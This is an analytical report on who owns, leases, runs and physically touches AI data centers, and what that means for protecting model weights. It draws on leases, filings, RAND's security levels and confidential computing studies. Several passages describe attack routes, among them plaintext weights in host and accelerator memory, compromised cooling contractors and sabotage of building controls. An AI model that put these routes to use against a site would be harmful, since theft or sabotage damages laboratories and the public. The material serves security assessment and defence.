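# Ownership, Leasing and Operational Control in Security Assessments of AI Compute

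## The companies at an AI computing site and the four kinds of control

An AI computing site is a data center, or a campus of several, that houses the specialised chips on which companies train and run large AI models. An AI laboratory, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops these models, may own a site, rent an entire site, or buy computing capacity at one from a cloud company. In each case, other firms may guard the site, keep the power on, replace broken parts and administer the servers. This matters for security because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make it up, can run the model.

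Public statements do not always make clear which company does what. On 12 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in American computing, "building data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York". Fluidstack is a neocloud, one of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips and often rent the buildings they use. "Building" can mean paying for a data center, commissioning it, constructing it or installing its machines, and Fluidstack (2025) used the same verb for its own part in the deal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called the project the first large build-out that Anthropic had "taken on directly". Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership* said that Anthropic was building "its own" data centers. Yet Fortune (2025) pointed out that TeraWulf,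 a cryptocurrency-mining data center developer, had already disclosed projects with Fluidstack in the same two states, and the newsletter *Neoclouds* (2026) later reported that Fluidstack rents its American sites from several landlords. The announcement alone did not show who owned the land, who would run the halls or who would administer the servers.

### From the landowner to the laboratory

Getting from a plot of land to a working AI model can involve up to seven kinds of company, though one firm often fills several of the roles.

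- The landowner holds the site and, at many campuses, the connection to the power grid. Several of the landlords in this market are former bitcoin miners, who had secured large amounts of electricity before AI companies wanted it.
- The developer puts up the building. It may hand over a bare shell with power or a finished data center with cooling and electrical equipment in place.
- The lender finances the building or the chips, commonly against a claim on them or on the rent.
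- The facility operator runs the building day to day: doors, guards, power, cooling and the contractors who service them.
- The chip owner holds title to the accelerators, the processors that do the AI work. This can be a company with no technical role at all. *Neoclouds* describes a financing vehicle that buys Google's accelerators with borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic.
- The cluster operator installs and administers the servers, the networks between them and their firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath the operating system.
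- The AI laboratory puts its code, data and weights on the machines.

*Neoclouds* describes a lease in Ward County, Texas, that involves most of these roles. Ionic Digital owns the property and mined bitcoin there until late 2025. In October 2025 it signed a 10.5-year lease with a subsidiary of the neocloud Nscale, which pays the taxes, insurance, maintenance and construction costs. Nscale announced that it would install about 104,000 NVIDIA chips there and supply Microsoft with computing from the third quarter of 2026. NVIDIA guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million. A search for the landowner would turn up Ionic, which mainly supplies power and collects rent.

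The lease also gives Microsoft the right to step in within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent, so the company in charge of the halls could change about as quickly as a bankruptcy court acts. The lease terms divide up costs rather than work, so Nscale pays for maintenance but may hire anyone to do it.

### Four questions to ask of any site

A security assessment can cut through the chain by asking four things:

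1. Title: who owns the land, the building and the chips?
2. Facility operation: who runs the doors, guards, power, cooling and contractors?
3. Network and firmware management: who installs and administers the servers, their firmware and their networks?
4. Physical touch: who can put their hands on the machines?

The four kinds of control are treated separately because each lets a company do different things. A title holder has rights it can enforce in court but may have no key to the server hall. A facility operator decides who can enter. The company that manages networks and firmware can reach thousands of machines remotely through the management plane, the set of systems that administrators use to control a cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises the management plane can spread across the whole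 cluster. People who can touch the machines don't need remote access to compromise them. A Lawfare article about American and Chinese companies that rent space in the same buildings observed that an attacker inside a shared data center can plant a device or alter the hardware without a complex hack.

Different companies can hold different kinds of control at the same site, as the neocloud CoreWeave shows. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported by Bisnow, CoreWeave wrote of its rented sites that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". Its landlords included the colocation companies Digital Realty and Flexential, which rent out space, power and cooling for customers' machines. CoreWeave has since begun to acquire buildings, but by the count in *Neoclouds* it still rented essentially all of its 49 data centers in March 2026. CoreWeave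 claims in its *2025 Annual Report* that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud.

Now suppose that a property fund owns one of those buildings, a colocation company runs it, the neocloud administers the servers, and the server maker sends its own technicians to replace failed parts. Each of the four questions then has a different answer, and none of those answers is the laboratory whose weights are on the machines. In practice, the question of who touches the hardware will usually have several answers, since guards, electricians, cooling engineers and server technicians all come near the racks.

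### What there is to protect

Most discussions put a model's weights first, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why. Reproducing a leading model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing; the report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids all of this. He needs the model's architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). He also escapes the laboratory's monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that he could strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

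The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but RAND had counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of documented thefts offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

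RAND's study covered only weights, but a computing site has at least three other targets worth attacking. The first is the training code and the research ideas in it. A later RAND report notes that, unlike weights, these are hard to centralise because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. They can also leak when somebody happens to see a screen. The second is the integrity of a training run, which an attacker could damage by tampering with the data or with the checkpoints, the snapshots engineers save so they can resume after a failure. The third is availability. Large runs tie up very expensive hardware, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the cost of idle machines complicates any decision to stop and contain an incident.

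These assets do not all depend on the same companies. Copying weights requires access to the data, so the cluster operator and the people who handle the servers matter most. Stopping a run only requires cutting the power or the cooling, which the facility operator can do without access to the model.

### Where the weights sit

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) follows a finished model's weights through a cluster that serves the model to users. The weights begin as files in storage. When the service starts, servers fetch the files over the cluster's network and load them into host memory, the ordinary memory of each server. The weights then cross a link called PCIe into the accelerator's own high-speed memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so the servers spread it over many, which exchange data over links faster than PCIe,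 such as NVIDIA's NVLink.

For most of this route, anyone who reaches the weights can read them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) state in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that in ordinary operation the weights are plaintext in host memory and on the interconnect, where a sufficiently privileged administrator or a person with physical access can read them. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to keep data from the machine's own administrator during processing, removes part of this exposure.

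| Where the weights are | Ordinary operation | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, if the laboratory follows basic practice; readable to whoever holds the keys | Unchanged |
| Network between servers | Depends on the cluster | Harder to cover than links inside one server |
| Host memory | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Link from host to accelerator | Plaintext | Encrypted |
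| Links between accelerators in a server | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | Disputed; probably plaintext behind access controls |

The two papers in the last row disagree about whether confidential computing encrypts weights in accelerator memory. Asad and Grunseid say it does. Jain and colleagues say it controls who may read that memory but leaves the contents in plaintext, because the chip needs the weights at full speed for every calculation. Their account is more credible. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they state that they measured its speed and assumed its security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, also treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation. So a person with the right equipment and enough time at the machine remains a threat even where a remote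 administrator can no longer see the weights.

The speed measurements look sound, since Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on the same server with the protection on and off. They found a speed loss of about 1 to 3% when serving models on a well-configured system, 30 to 40% when serving with stock software settings, and 10 to 13% in training. Jain and colleagues, citing other work, put the delay at 10 to 20% and say that most models run without the protection. Even if the lower figures hold generally, an assessor cannot assume that a given site has the protection switched on.

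Jain and colleagues consider training more favourable for security than serving, because the weights change constantly during a run and stay within a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a finished model sits unchanged in many rented locations at once. That comparison leaves out the many checkpoints that a long run writes to storage. The Foundation for American Innovation calls a checkpoint "a portable copy of the model".

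The size of frontier model weights offers some protection along the whole route. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that the weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and it is hard to move them covertly over a network. Their size helps much less against someone who can carry storage drives out of the building.

### RAND's five security levels

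How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and people in the field describe it with a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and estimates which of them each of five grades of attacker could carry out. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that would probably stop one grade of attacker and all those below it. The right-hand column of the table lists some of the physical measures that RAND attached to each level.

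| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Use of a cloud provider's data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guards, entry by authorisation only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Routine sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
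| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | No personal devices near the weights, a record of every access |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. The scale is still in use. The later RAND report extends it from weights to research ideas, and the SL5 Standard is named after its highest level.

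RAND addressed the scale's measures to the AI laboratory, but at a site with several companies, whoever runs the building has to carry out nearly everything in the right-hand column. A laboratory that rents can require sweeps and access records in its contract, but its own staff can do this work only if the operator lets them in. RAND also warned that effort to stop one kind of attack does not make up for gaps in defenses against another, so excellent software security at the laboratory does not protect an unguarded loading dock.

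### Ownership as evidence

This suggests that the protection of a laboratory's weights depends on who can act on the machines, and that ownership is weak evidence of who that is. For example, Nscale owns the West Virginia campus where it intends to supply Microsoft with chips, but in Ward County it rents from Ionic to serve the same customer. At both sites, Nscale would install the machines and run them as a service. *Neoclouds* concludes that such differences in ownership are financing choices.

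A fair objection to the thesis is that ownership and control go together at some sites. An owner picks the operator and sets the terms, and hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, often own and run their buildings. Published analysis gives little help in deciding how often this happens, because much of it starts from the simple case. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its study to sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and said that other ownership models make the problem "fractal". IAPS counts weaknesses where "defensive responsibility is spread across multiple vendors and providers" among the most urgent to fix.

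A laboratory is not necessarily safer when it does everything itself. At SL1, RAND advised organisations to rely on established cloud platforms and security products because home-made ones tend to add weaknesses. A company that has guarded data centers for twenty years may well do it better than a laboratory that is new to the work. The thesis would be wrong if ownership reliably brought the other kinds of control with it, so that laboratories that own their halls also employ the guards, administer the firmware and change the parts, while laboratories that rent do none of these things.

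## What ownership and leases give a laboratory, and what they leave with others

Whether ownership brings the other kinds of control depends first on the contract terms. Deals for AI computing take about seven forms, which the table orders by how much the laboratory receives. The table shows the usual division of work, but individual contracts often differ. People also use the names of these forms loosely, so an assessor should rely on a contract's clauses rather than its title.

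| Form of deal | What the laboratory receives | Who normally controls entry and guards | Who normally decides on alterations | Whose staff normally run the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service contract | Use of computing, with no claim to particular machines | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider's |
| Dedicated cluster | Use of machines that no other customer shares | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Provider's |
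| Colocation | Space, power and cooling for its own machines | Colocation company | Colocation company | Laboratory's, with the colocation company's technicians on request |
| Turnkey lease | A finished hall or building | Landlord's guards, working from the tenant's list | Landlord, or tenant with its consent | Tenant's |
| Lease of a powered shell | A bare building with a power connection | Tenant | Tenant, with the landlord's consent for structural work | Tenant's |
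| Build-to-suit lease | A building made to its own design | Whichever party the lease names | Tenant before construction, landlord's consent afterwards | Tenant's |
| Ownership | Title | Owner, or an operator it hires | Owner, often with its lender's consent | Owner's, or a contractor's |

In all three kinds of lease, the tenant is often a neocloud. The laboratory is then a cloud customer, whatever the lease allows the neocloud to do.

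### From a cloud contract to title

A cloud customer receives no space. One CoreWeave contract on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives the customer "the right to access and use the Services" for its own business and that of its affiliates. CoreWeave has to provide enough people with the right skills, so it is responsible for hiring and supervising them. A second CoreWeave contract allows contractors, contingent workers, agents and approved subcontractors, as well as employees, to provide the services. If the customer is the one who approves subcontractors, it can keep a particular firm away from the machines it uses, but it probably has no say in who works a given shift.

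Cloud customers may also find it hard to leave. Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, dates from 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) sets out the terms of its main deals. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion however much computing it uses, and it can end either contract only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. Threatening to leave is one of the few ways a customer can influence a provider's guards and staff, and under terms like these the threat works only if the contract makes poor security a material breach. Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI more easily, by cancelling on 90 days' notice after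 an initial period.

A dedicated cluster keeps other customers' software off the servers, but the provider still administers them, in a building it may not control. Anthropic's deal with the neocloud Lambda, presumably for dedicated machines given the deal's size, comes to about $41.3 billion and runs into 2034. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its own lease of the facility in time, so Anthropic agreed to the deal before Lambda had the right to occupy the building.

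w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, had linked the deal to a data center in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, an infrastructure company, was developing the building and NVIDIA reportedly held the lease. None of the companies had commented publicly. If the report is right, Lambda would have to rent from NVIDIA, which rents from Hut 8, before Anthropic could use a single chip there. An assessor could examine Lambda's staff and procedures at that stage, but not the terms on which Lambda would occupy the building.

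A colocation license that Los Angeles County planned to take in an existing data center divides the work between the county and the licensor. County staff are on site daily to monitor the systems, maintain hardware and software, and deal with network faults. The licensor supplies 870 kilowatts of power, the cooling, the fire protection and the access control system, so the county runs its own servers but relies on another company for physical access control. A license also normally gives the county a weaker right to keep others out than a lease would, because a license is only permission to use a space, while a lease gives the tenant possession.

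Turnkey landlords deliver a hall with working power and cooling, and commonly keep running them. STACK Infrastructure's *Lease Policies and Procedures* (2025) divides control of access between landlord and tenant. The tenant names up to three primary contacts, who add people to an access list and remove them. Only people on the list may enter as the tenant's representatives or send the landlord work orders. The landlord's security staff rely on the tenant to tell them of status changes, so a dismissed technician whom the tenant forgot to remove might still get in. The landlord's own guards and engineers presumably enter under other rules.

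Tenants can also bargain over who their landlord deals with. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025), for one of the buildings that this developer rents to CoreWeave, defines an "Acceptable Counterparty" to exclude the tenant's competitors. Tenants commonly ask for such a term when they worry about who might own their building next. Applied Digital must also meet agreed service levels for power or give credits, and CoreWeave can terminate the lease if the landlord misses certain installation and delivery requirements. Service credits compensate a tenant for outages but are a poor remedy for the theft of a model.

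A tenant that rents a powered shell installs the cooling and electrical equipment itself, so it normally runs the inside of the building. It is also in a good position to keep the landlord out. *Data Center Lease Considerations*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises tenants of data center buildings to restrict access by landlords and their agents as well as by strangers. The firm says the same concern affects clauses on maintenance, construction, signs and confidentiality, partly because tenants often do not want the public to know who they are.

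Laboratories may have other reasons to move toward shells. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, sees what looks like "more vertical integration down to the power" in Anthropic's computing strategy and treats this as a way to raise margins. A laboratory that took on buildings to save money would also have to manage guards and cooling contractors, whether or not it was good at it.

Build-to-suit leases let the tenant settle the design before construction starts. It can ask for stronger walls, better camera coverage, or cooling equipment that engineers can reach without passing the racks. But it may have less daily control than the tenant of a shell. Macquarie (2026), with Anthropic and the Singaporean state investor GIC, announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will "develop, operate and lease" purpose-built data centers to Anthropic. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own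 the platform, so the investors' company will run buildings designed for Anthropic.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* described the Theseus sites as dedicated to Anthropic alone. In their announcement, the partners called Anthropic the "anchor tenant", which means the main tenant but not necessarily the only one. They have named no sites, and until they do, an assessor should not assume that Anthropic will be the only customer there.

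In a draft of its prospectus, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic said that it was increasingly building its own AI infrastructure and moving toward dedicated data centers and directly leased chips. That wording is easy to misread, because Anthropic gets a more direct contract but partners still run the data centers. Under the strategy, called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the real estate, power and data center operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report.

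Even owning a building may give a company less than it seems to, because the company can still rent the land beneath it. At Abernathy in Texas, according to an agreement filed with TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*, Aligned Data Centers owns about 120 acres and leases part of them to FS AB LLC, which holds the building and leases space in it to Fluidstack. FS AB appears to be the joint venture between TeraWulf and Fluidstack that Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* describes, which would make Fluidstack a part-owner of its landlord. That may be why the agreement requires Fluidstack to enforce its lease at arm's length.

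### Rights that landlords, lenders and guarantors keep

Even a tenant with a long lease can't refuse every visitor. A typical clause, from a lease among the papers of the Parliament of Bermuda, lets the landlord's people enter on 72 hours' written notice, "with or without workmen", to inspect the premises or carry out certain repairs. In an emergency they don't have to give notice. Data center tenants can bargain for escorts and longer notice, but will find it harder to remove the emergency exception, since the landlord may need to enter quickly in a fire. An attacker who can set off an alarm or cause a leak can create an emergency, so an assessor should ask who accompanies the crew that responds.

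The landlord may have few staff, or none. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, traces the financing of five data centers, with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, that Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic's use. At each site, a company created for that project borrows from investors, pays for construction, owns the data center and collects the rent. Lenders like this arrangement because it keeps the assets, contracts and debts of one project together. An assessor will therefore often learn more from the parent company and whoever manages the property than from the company named on the title. Some parent companies also guarantee their subsidiaries' obligations, as Applied Digital does for the two companies that rent buildings to CoreWeave.

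Lenders have a claim on the building that they do not exercise while the rent is paid. Epoch AI notes that the completed facilities are collateral if payments stop. The lenders' options then depend on loan documents that companies seldom publish in full, but lenders to such projects can commonly seize the project company, force a sale or bring in a new manager. Because they want rent and would rather not run a data center, they have good reason to keep a paying tenant and a competent facility operator in place. The danger is in the changeover, when unpaid contractors may leave and people the laboratory has never vetted may receive keys.

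TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) gives more detail about guarantors. It covers two buildings at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in New York State, which Fluidstack leases for ten years. If Fluidstack misses its rent or becomes insolvent, Google can pay a fee to end the lease, or pay the rent due and take over as tenant. Google's support for each lease starts only when that lease does. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack* put the support at $3.2 billion, after an expansion of the deal, and the warrants at about 14% of TeraWulf. Google, the tenant's guarantor, could therefore become a substantial shareholder in the landlord. An assessor who read only the lease would miss TeraWulf's agreements with "certain providers", which it did not name and whose property will be on the premises. These providers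 can also remedy Fluidstack's defaults and in some circumstances take over its leases.

At Abernathy the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on its rent, and the landlord notifies Google.
2. The landlord and Google have 90 days to agree on a replacement tenant. The newcomer has to sign any separate agreements that Google considers necessary.
3. If they cannot agree, Google has 30 days to verify the default and then either let the lease end, for a fee, or take it over. After a missed payment without insolvency, Google can postpone this choice.
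4. During the first six years Google has to take the lease over, unless the machines installed there can draw less than half of an agreed amount of power.
5. The parties have 15 days to sign the transfer. If they don't, the agreement treats them as having signed.

Unless Google postpones its decision, it could become the tenant about four and a half months after the default. Epoch AI lists Abernathy among the five sites for Anthropic's machines, but Anthropic is not a party to this agreement. The landlord and Google, which develops competing models, would choose the new tenant of halls that may hold Anthropic's weights. Anthropic's own contract with Fluidstack may give it a say in that choice, and an assessor should look for such a clause.

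Google would be a reasonable company to take over a data center, since it has long run its own and Anthropic already relies on its cloud and chips. But CNA reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, flagged that Google, Amazon and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Taking over a lease would give Google the tenant's rights over the space, but not by itself the administrator accounts on the servers or the keys to encrypted storage.

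### Title to the chips

The chips and the building usually have different owners. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's S-1 discloses five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU accelerators, for about $161.2 billion in rent excluding interest. According to CNA, neither side can cancel except after a default. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* puts the commitment under a single five-year lease at $125.2 billion, so the larger sum presumably covers more than one lease. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward the payments. If Anthropic defaults, much of the rent could fall due at once, and Anthropic might be unable to use the loan to pay it.

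In the deal that Epoch AI traced, Broadcom's name is on the leases, but AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose company like the financing vehicle described earlier, holds title to the racks. The company can draw on $34.5 billion of debt, of which Broadcom backs $30 billion. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it covers part of any shortfall. A $63 billion deal of October 2026 follows the same pattern, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic.

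Accounts of these deals differ on which company backs the chips. The Next Web, relaying Bloomberg, named Google as the backer of the first loan. Epoch AI, in a more detailed account, says Broadcom backs the chips and Google backs the buildings, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reached the same conclusion about the chips from other companies' filings. Their version is more likely to be right. This matters because the backer may end up deciding where the machines go.

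The title holder of leased machines has no reason to go near the racks as long as the laboratory pays its rent. When the lease ends, or after a default, the racks may leave the building. Accelerator memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the servers' storage drives keep theirs. A laboratory that owns its machines can shred the drives, but one that leases them needs a contract that lets it wipe or keep the drives before it returns any equipment.

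A default on payments for chips could lead to a sale that brings unfamiliar people into the hall to remove the machines, even if the rent on the hall is up to date. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs are harder to lease again than NVIDIA's chips because fewer users can work with them. Google is one of the obvious buyers. Under the Abernathy agreement, if Google buys certain equipment on the site, Fluidstack must let Google into the space for four months to remove it.

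### Control in the accounts

Because Anthropic's arrangements with Broadcom are leases in its accounts, Anthropic controls the racks in the accountant's sense of the word. The American rules on leases (ASC 842) and the international ones (IFRS 16) apply nearly the same test. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period, in return for payment. The customer has that control if, throughout the period, it has both

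- the right to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset, and
- the right to direct how the asset works and for what purpose.

If the supplier can swap one machine for another whenever it likes, there is no identified asset, which is why an ordinary cloud service normally does not count as a lease. A supplier that only operates or maintains the asset does not take control from the customer, because accountants treat that work as separate from deciding what the asset is for.

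Anthropic leases TPU racks at Lake Mariner from AI XPV for five years. It decides whether the racks train models or answer customers' questions, and it gets everything they produce, so it meets both conditions. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also pays Fluidstack for deployment and operating services at the site. Anthropic could meet both conditions for billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and so control it for accounting purposes, even if Fluidstack's staff installed it, updated its firmware, held every administrator account and replaced every broken part.

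An assessor can also go wrong by assuming that leased equipment is better protected than a purchased cloud service. A laboratory that buys a cloud service, keeps the encryption keys in its own offices and turns on confidential computing may expose less to its provider than one that leases unprotected racks and lets a contractor administer them. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments stood at about $265.6 billion in mid-2026, excluding equipment leases such as Broadcom's, according to Tom's Hardware. By 10 November, purchase commitments and leases together had reached $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The division between purchases and leases is useful to investors, but it does not separate exposed machines from protected ones, and the total does not show who runs them.

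### What title does change

Owners have some powers that tenants must bargain for, such as the power to replace whoever runs the building. An owner that loses confidence in its guard company or facility operator can end the contract and hire another without moving any machines. A tenant in a turnkey hall has to persuade the landlord to act. If that fails, the tenant may have to leave, which Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon allow only after an uncured breach.

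An owner can also raise the building's security standards after it opens. If new evidence suggests that attackers are planting devices in ceiling spaces, the owner can pay to close those spaces off, subject to building permits and perhaps its lender's consent. A build-to-suit tenant has most of its influence before construction starts. After that, it needs the agreement of the landlord, who may have other priorities.

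An owner can also keep a campus to itself, while a tenant's control over its neighbours depends on lease terms, such as the exclusion of competitors in Applied Digital's lease. This matters most at shared sites, where another customer's technicians and contractors have their own reasons to be in the corridors.

A large tenant can obtain much of this by contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic has committed to a 20-year lease from TeraWulf of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. A tenant with a lease that large and long could probably insist on vetting the facility operator and keeping other customers out. If it did, it might have more practical control than a laboratory that owned a building but signed a long management contract with no security terms.

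Ownership also does not determine whom the laboratory hires to run the building. A laboratory that bought its building and kept the old landlord's facility operator would have the same people at the doors as before. Dismissing the operator is also risky, because during the handover the outgoing staff still have access and know that they are losing the contract.

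## Who runs the building

The facility operator keeps the access list for its own engineers, guards and contractors, and tenants usually have little say over it. Tenants normally keep a separate list for their own people, as under STACK's lease policies.

Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* describes both lists and how a person gets in. The report, a common type of audit of a service company's controls, covers 18 buildings in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf in 2023. The buildings are colocation sites, not AI campuses, but Digital Realty is also one of CoreWeave's landlords, and other operators publish similar rules.

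1. The customer's approvers add names to its list, or remove them, through an online portal.
2. Guards issue a permanent badge to each regular worker on the list. Visitors need advance approval, show government photo identification, sign in and name the person they have come to see.
3. A badge reader, a biometric reader or both control the door of each suite. Visitors without approval to walk alone stay with an escort from the customer or the operator.
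4. Guards watch the cameras and the log of door use around the clock. The system alerts them if someone holds a door open or uses a master key, which the operator keeps for emergencies.
5. When someone leaves the job, the customer has to ask the operator to disable the badge.

CoreSite's *Access Policies & Rules* advises customers to check their lists every quarter to catch requests they forgot to make, but a badge could still work for almost three months between checks. Operators also have some power over their customers' people. QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* lets the site's manager remove a customer's staff or contractors from the approved list for breaking house rules.

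Digital Realty's site managers or engineers approve badges for the company's own employees and contractors. Customers have to trust the company's background checks on employees, which go only as far as local law permits. The guards may work for another firm. Salute, which claims to serve 80% of data center operators worldwide, supplies guards and security technology from construction through daily operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

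The operator's engineers look after the backup batteries, generators, cooling and fire systems. Most of this work protects the laboratory. Some of the German buildings have sprinklers that stay dry until both a detector signals and heat melts a metal link, so an intruder can't flood the servers by setting off a smoke alarm. But all the equipment needs regular servicing, which gives technicians from other companies a legitimate reason to be in the building.

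### Records of who came in

A laboratory knows whom it approved and what work it ordered, but it may not know who entered. Digital Realty does not share access logs or camera footage with customers unless an investigation requires it, and it keeps the footage for at least 90 days. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a laboratory could take months to notice the theft, and by then the footage may no longer exist.

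Some operators let customers keep their own records. Equinix, a large colocation company, puts a camera facing the door inside each customer's cage, a fenced area within a hall. Customers can ask to add cameras that film only their own space, and a reader that logs people as they leave. On its customer forum, Equinix gives privacy law as a reason for limiting such equipment, because a customer that films Equinix's employees becomes legally responsible for their personal data. A laboratory might avoid this problem by negotiating for regular copies of the door log with staff numbers instead of names.

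### Where the operator's authority stops

Every site has a boundary beyond which the operator's staff need the customer's permission. The table shows where that boundary usually lies, though a contract can move it.

| Where the operator's authority stops | Where its staff can normally go unescorted | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Shared roads and the power connection | The grounds and everything on them |
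| Building | The grounds and outdoor equipment | Doors, guards, cooling and power indoors |
| Hall | Corridors, loading dock, plant rooms | Entry to the hall |
| Cage | The hall around the cage | Entry to the cage |
| Rack | Everywhere up to the rack doors | The rack locks |

If the customer controls the whole hall instead of only its racks, the operator's cleaners, electricians and guards can no longer be alone with the machines. That control can be weaker in practice than on paper, because many AI servers now use liquid cooling and the operator's engineers may have to work on pipes inside the hall.

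Equinix's rules show how a customer can gain more control over access to its cage. By default, a customer may add its own locks and readers, but these devices cannot open the door independently or override Equinix's system, and the customer must give Equinix two cards for any card reader it adds. With a special order, the customer can have all of Equinix's devices removed and install its own system. The customer is then responsible for all access to the cage and for any harm that results if engineers can't get in quickly. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency.

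A laboratory that controls the whole building needs guards on every shift and engineers who can deal with a failed chiller at night. If it does not already have these staff, a contract that requires an escort inside the data hall may protect the model weights better than a new guard force.

### Building control systems

Engineers run most of the equipment through a building control system, a network of sensors, controllers and software that adjusts cooling, airflow and power. It commonly also connects to generators, fire alarms, lifts and doors. Bloomberg Government quotes Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cybersecurity official, as saying that an attacker who compromised such systems could "essentially shut down all those computers".

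The companies that maintain the equipment often connect to it remotely. *Hackers Don't Need Your Passwords, They Just Need Your HVAC Contractor* (2026), a trade article about heating and cooling firms, cites a list of common weaknesses from the security company Dragos that includes remote connections engineers set up for convenience and suppliers whose own security varies. An attacker who steals a cooling contractor's login could therefore reach a building's controls without having to get past its guards.

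Someone who controls the building's cooling could stop a training run without reaching a server. A large run divides one calculation among thousands of accelerators that must stay synchronized. If he cuts the cooling to one row, its chips slow down or shut off, and the rest have to wait. Engineers can restart from the last checkpoint, so the laboratory loses the work done since then and the time it takes to repair the hall. Overheating can also destroy hardware, which may take much longer to replace. The effects also depend on which system is attacked. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a paper on data center power, finds that attacks on management software mostly degrade service or cause malfunctions, while attacks on power converters spread faster through racks and whole systems.

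*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states might block a rival's AI project, classifies attacks on chip cooling as overt because the victim would notice them. That may be true of a shutdown, but a small rise in coolant temperature that slowed the chips for weeks could look like poor maintenance. The facility operator would hold most of the data needed to tell whether it was sabotage.

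Evidence about how exposed building systems are comes mainly from companies that sell protection for them. Claroty's *State of CPS Security* examined more than 750,000 devices at large data centers. Of the roughly 174,600 that run power, cooling and similar building equipment, only 0.4% were directly open to the internet, but 18% were one step away from a system with risky internet connections. That second share was about a third for cooling devices and 41% for the units that distribute power to racks. Of the building management devices, 88% used insecure protocols, mostly ones that do not check who is sending a command. These figures measure possible routes for attack rather than successful attacks. The report also gives the number of building management devices as both 39,335 and 66,395.

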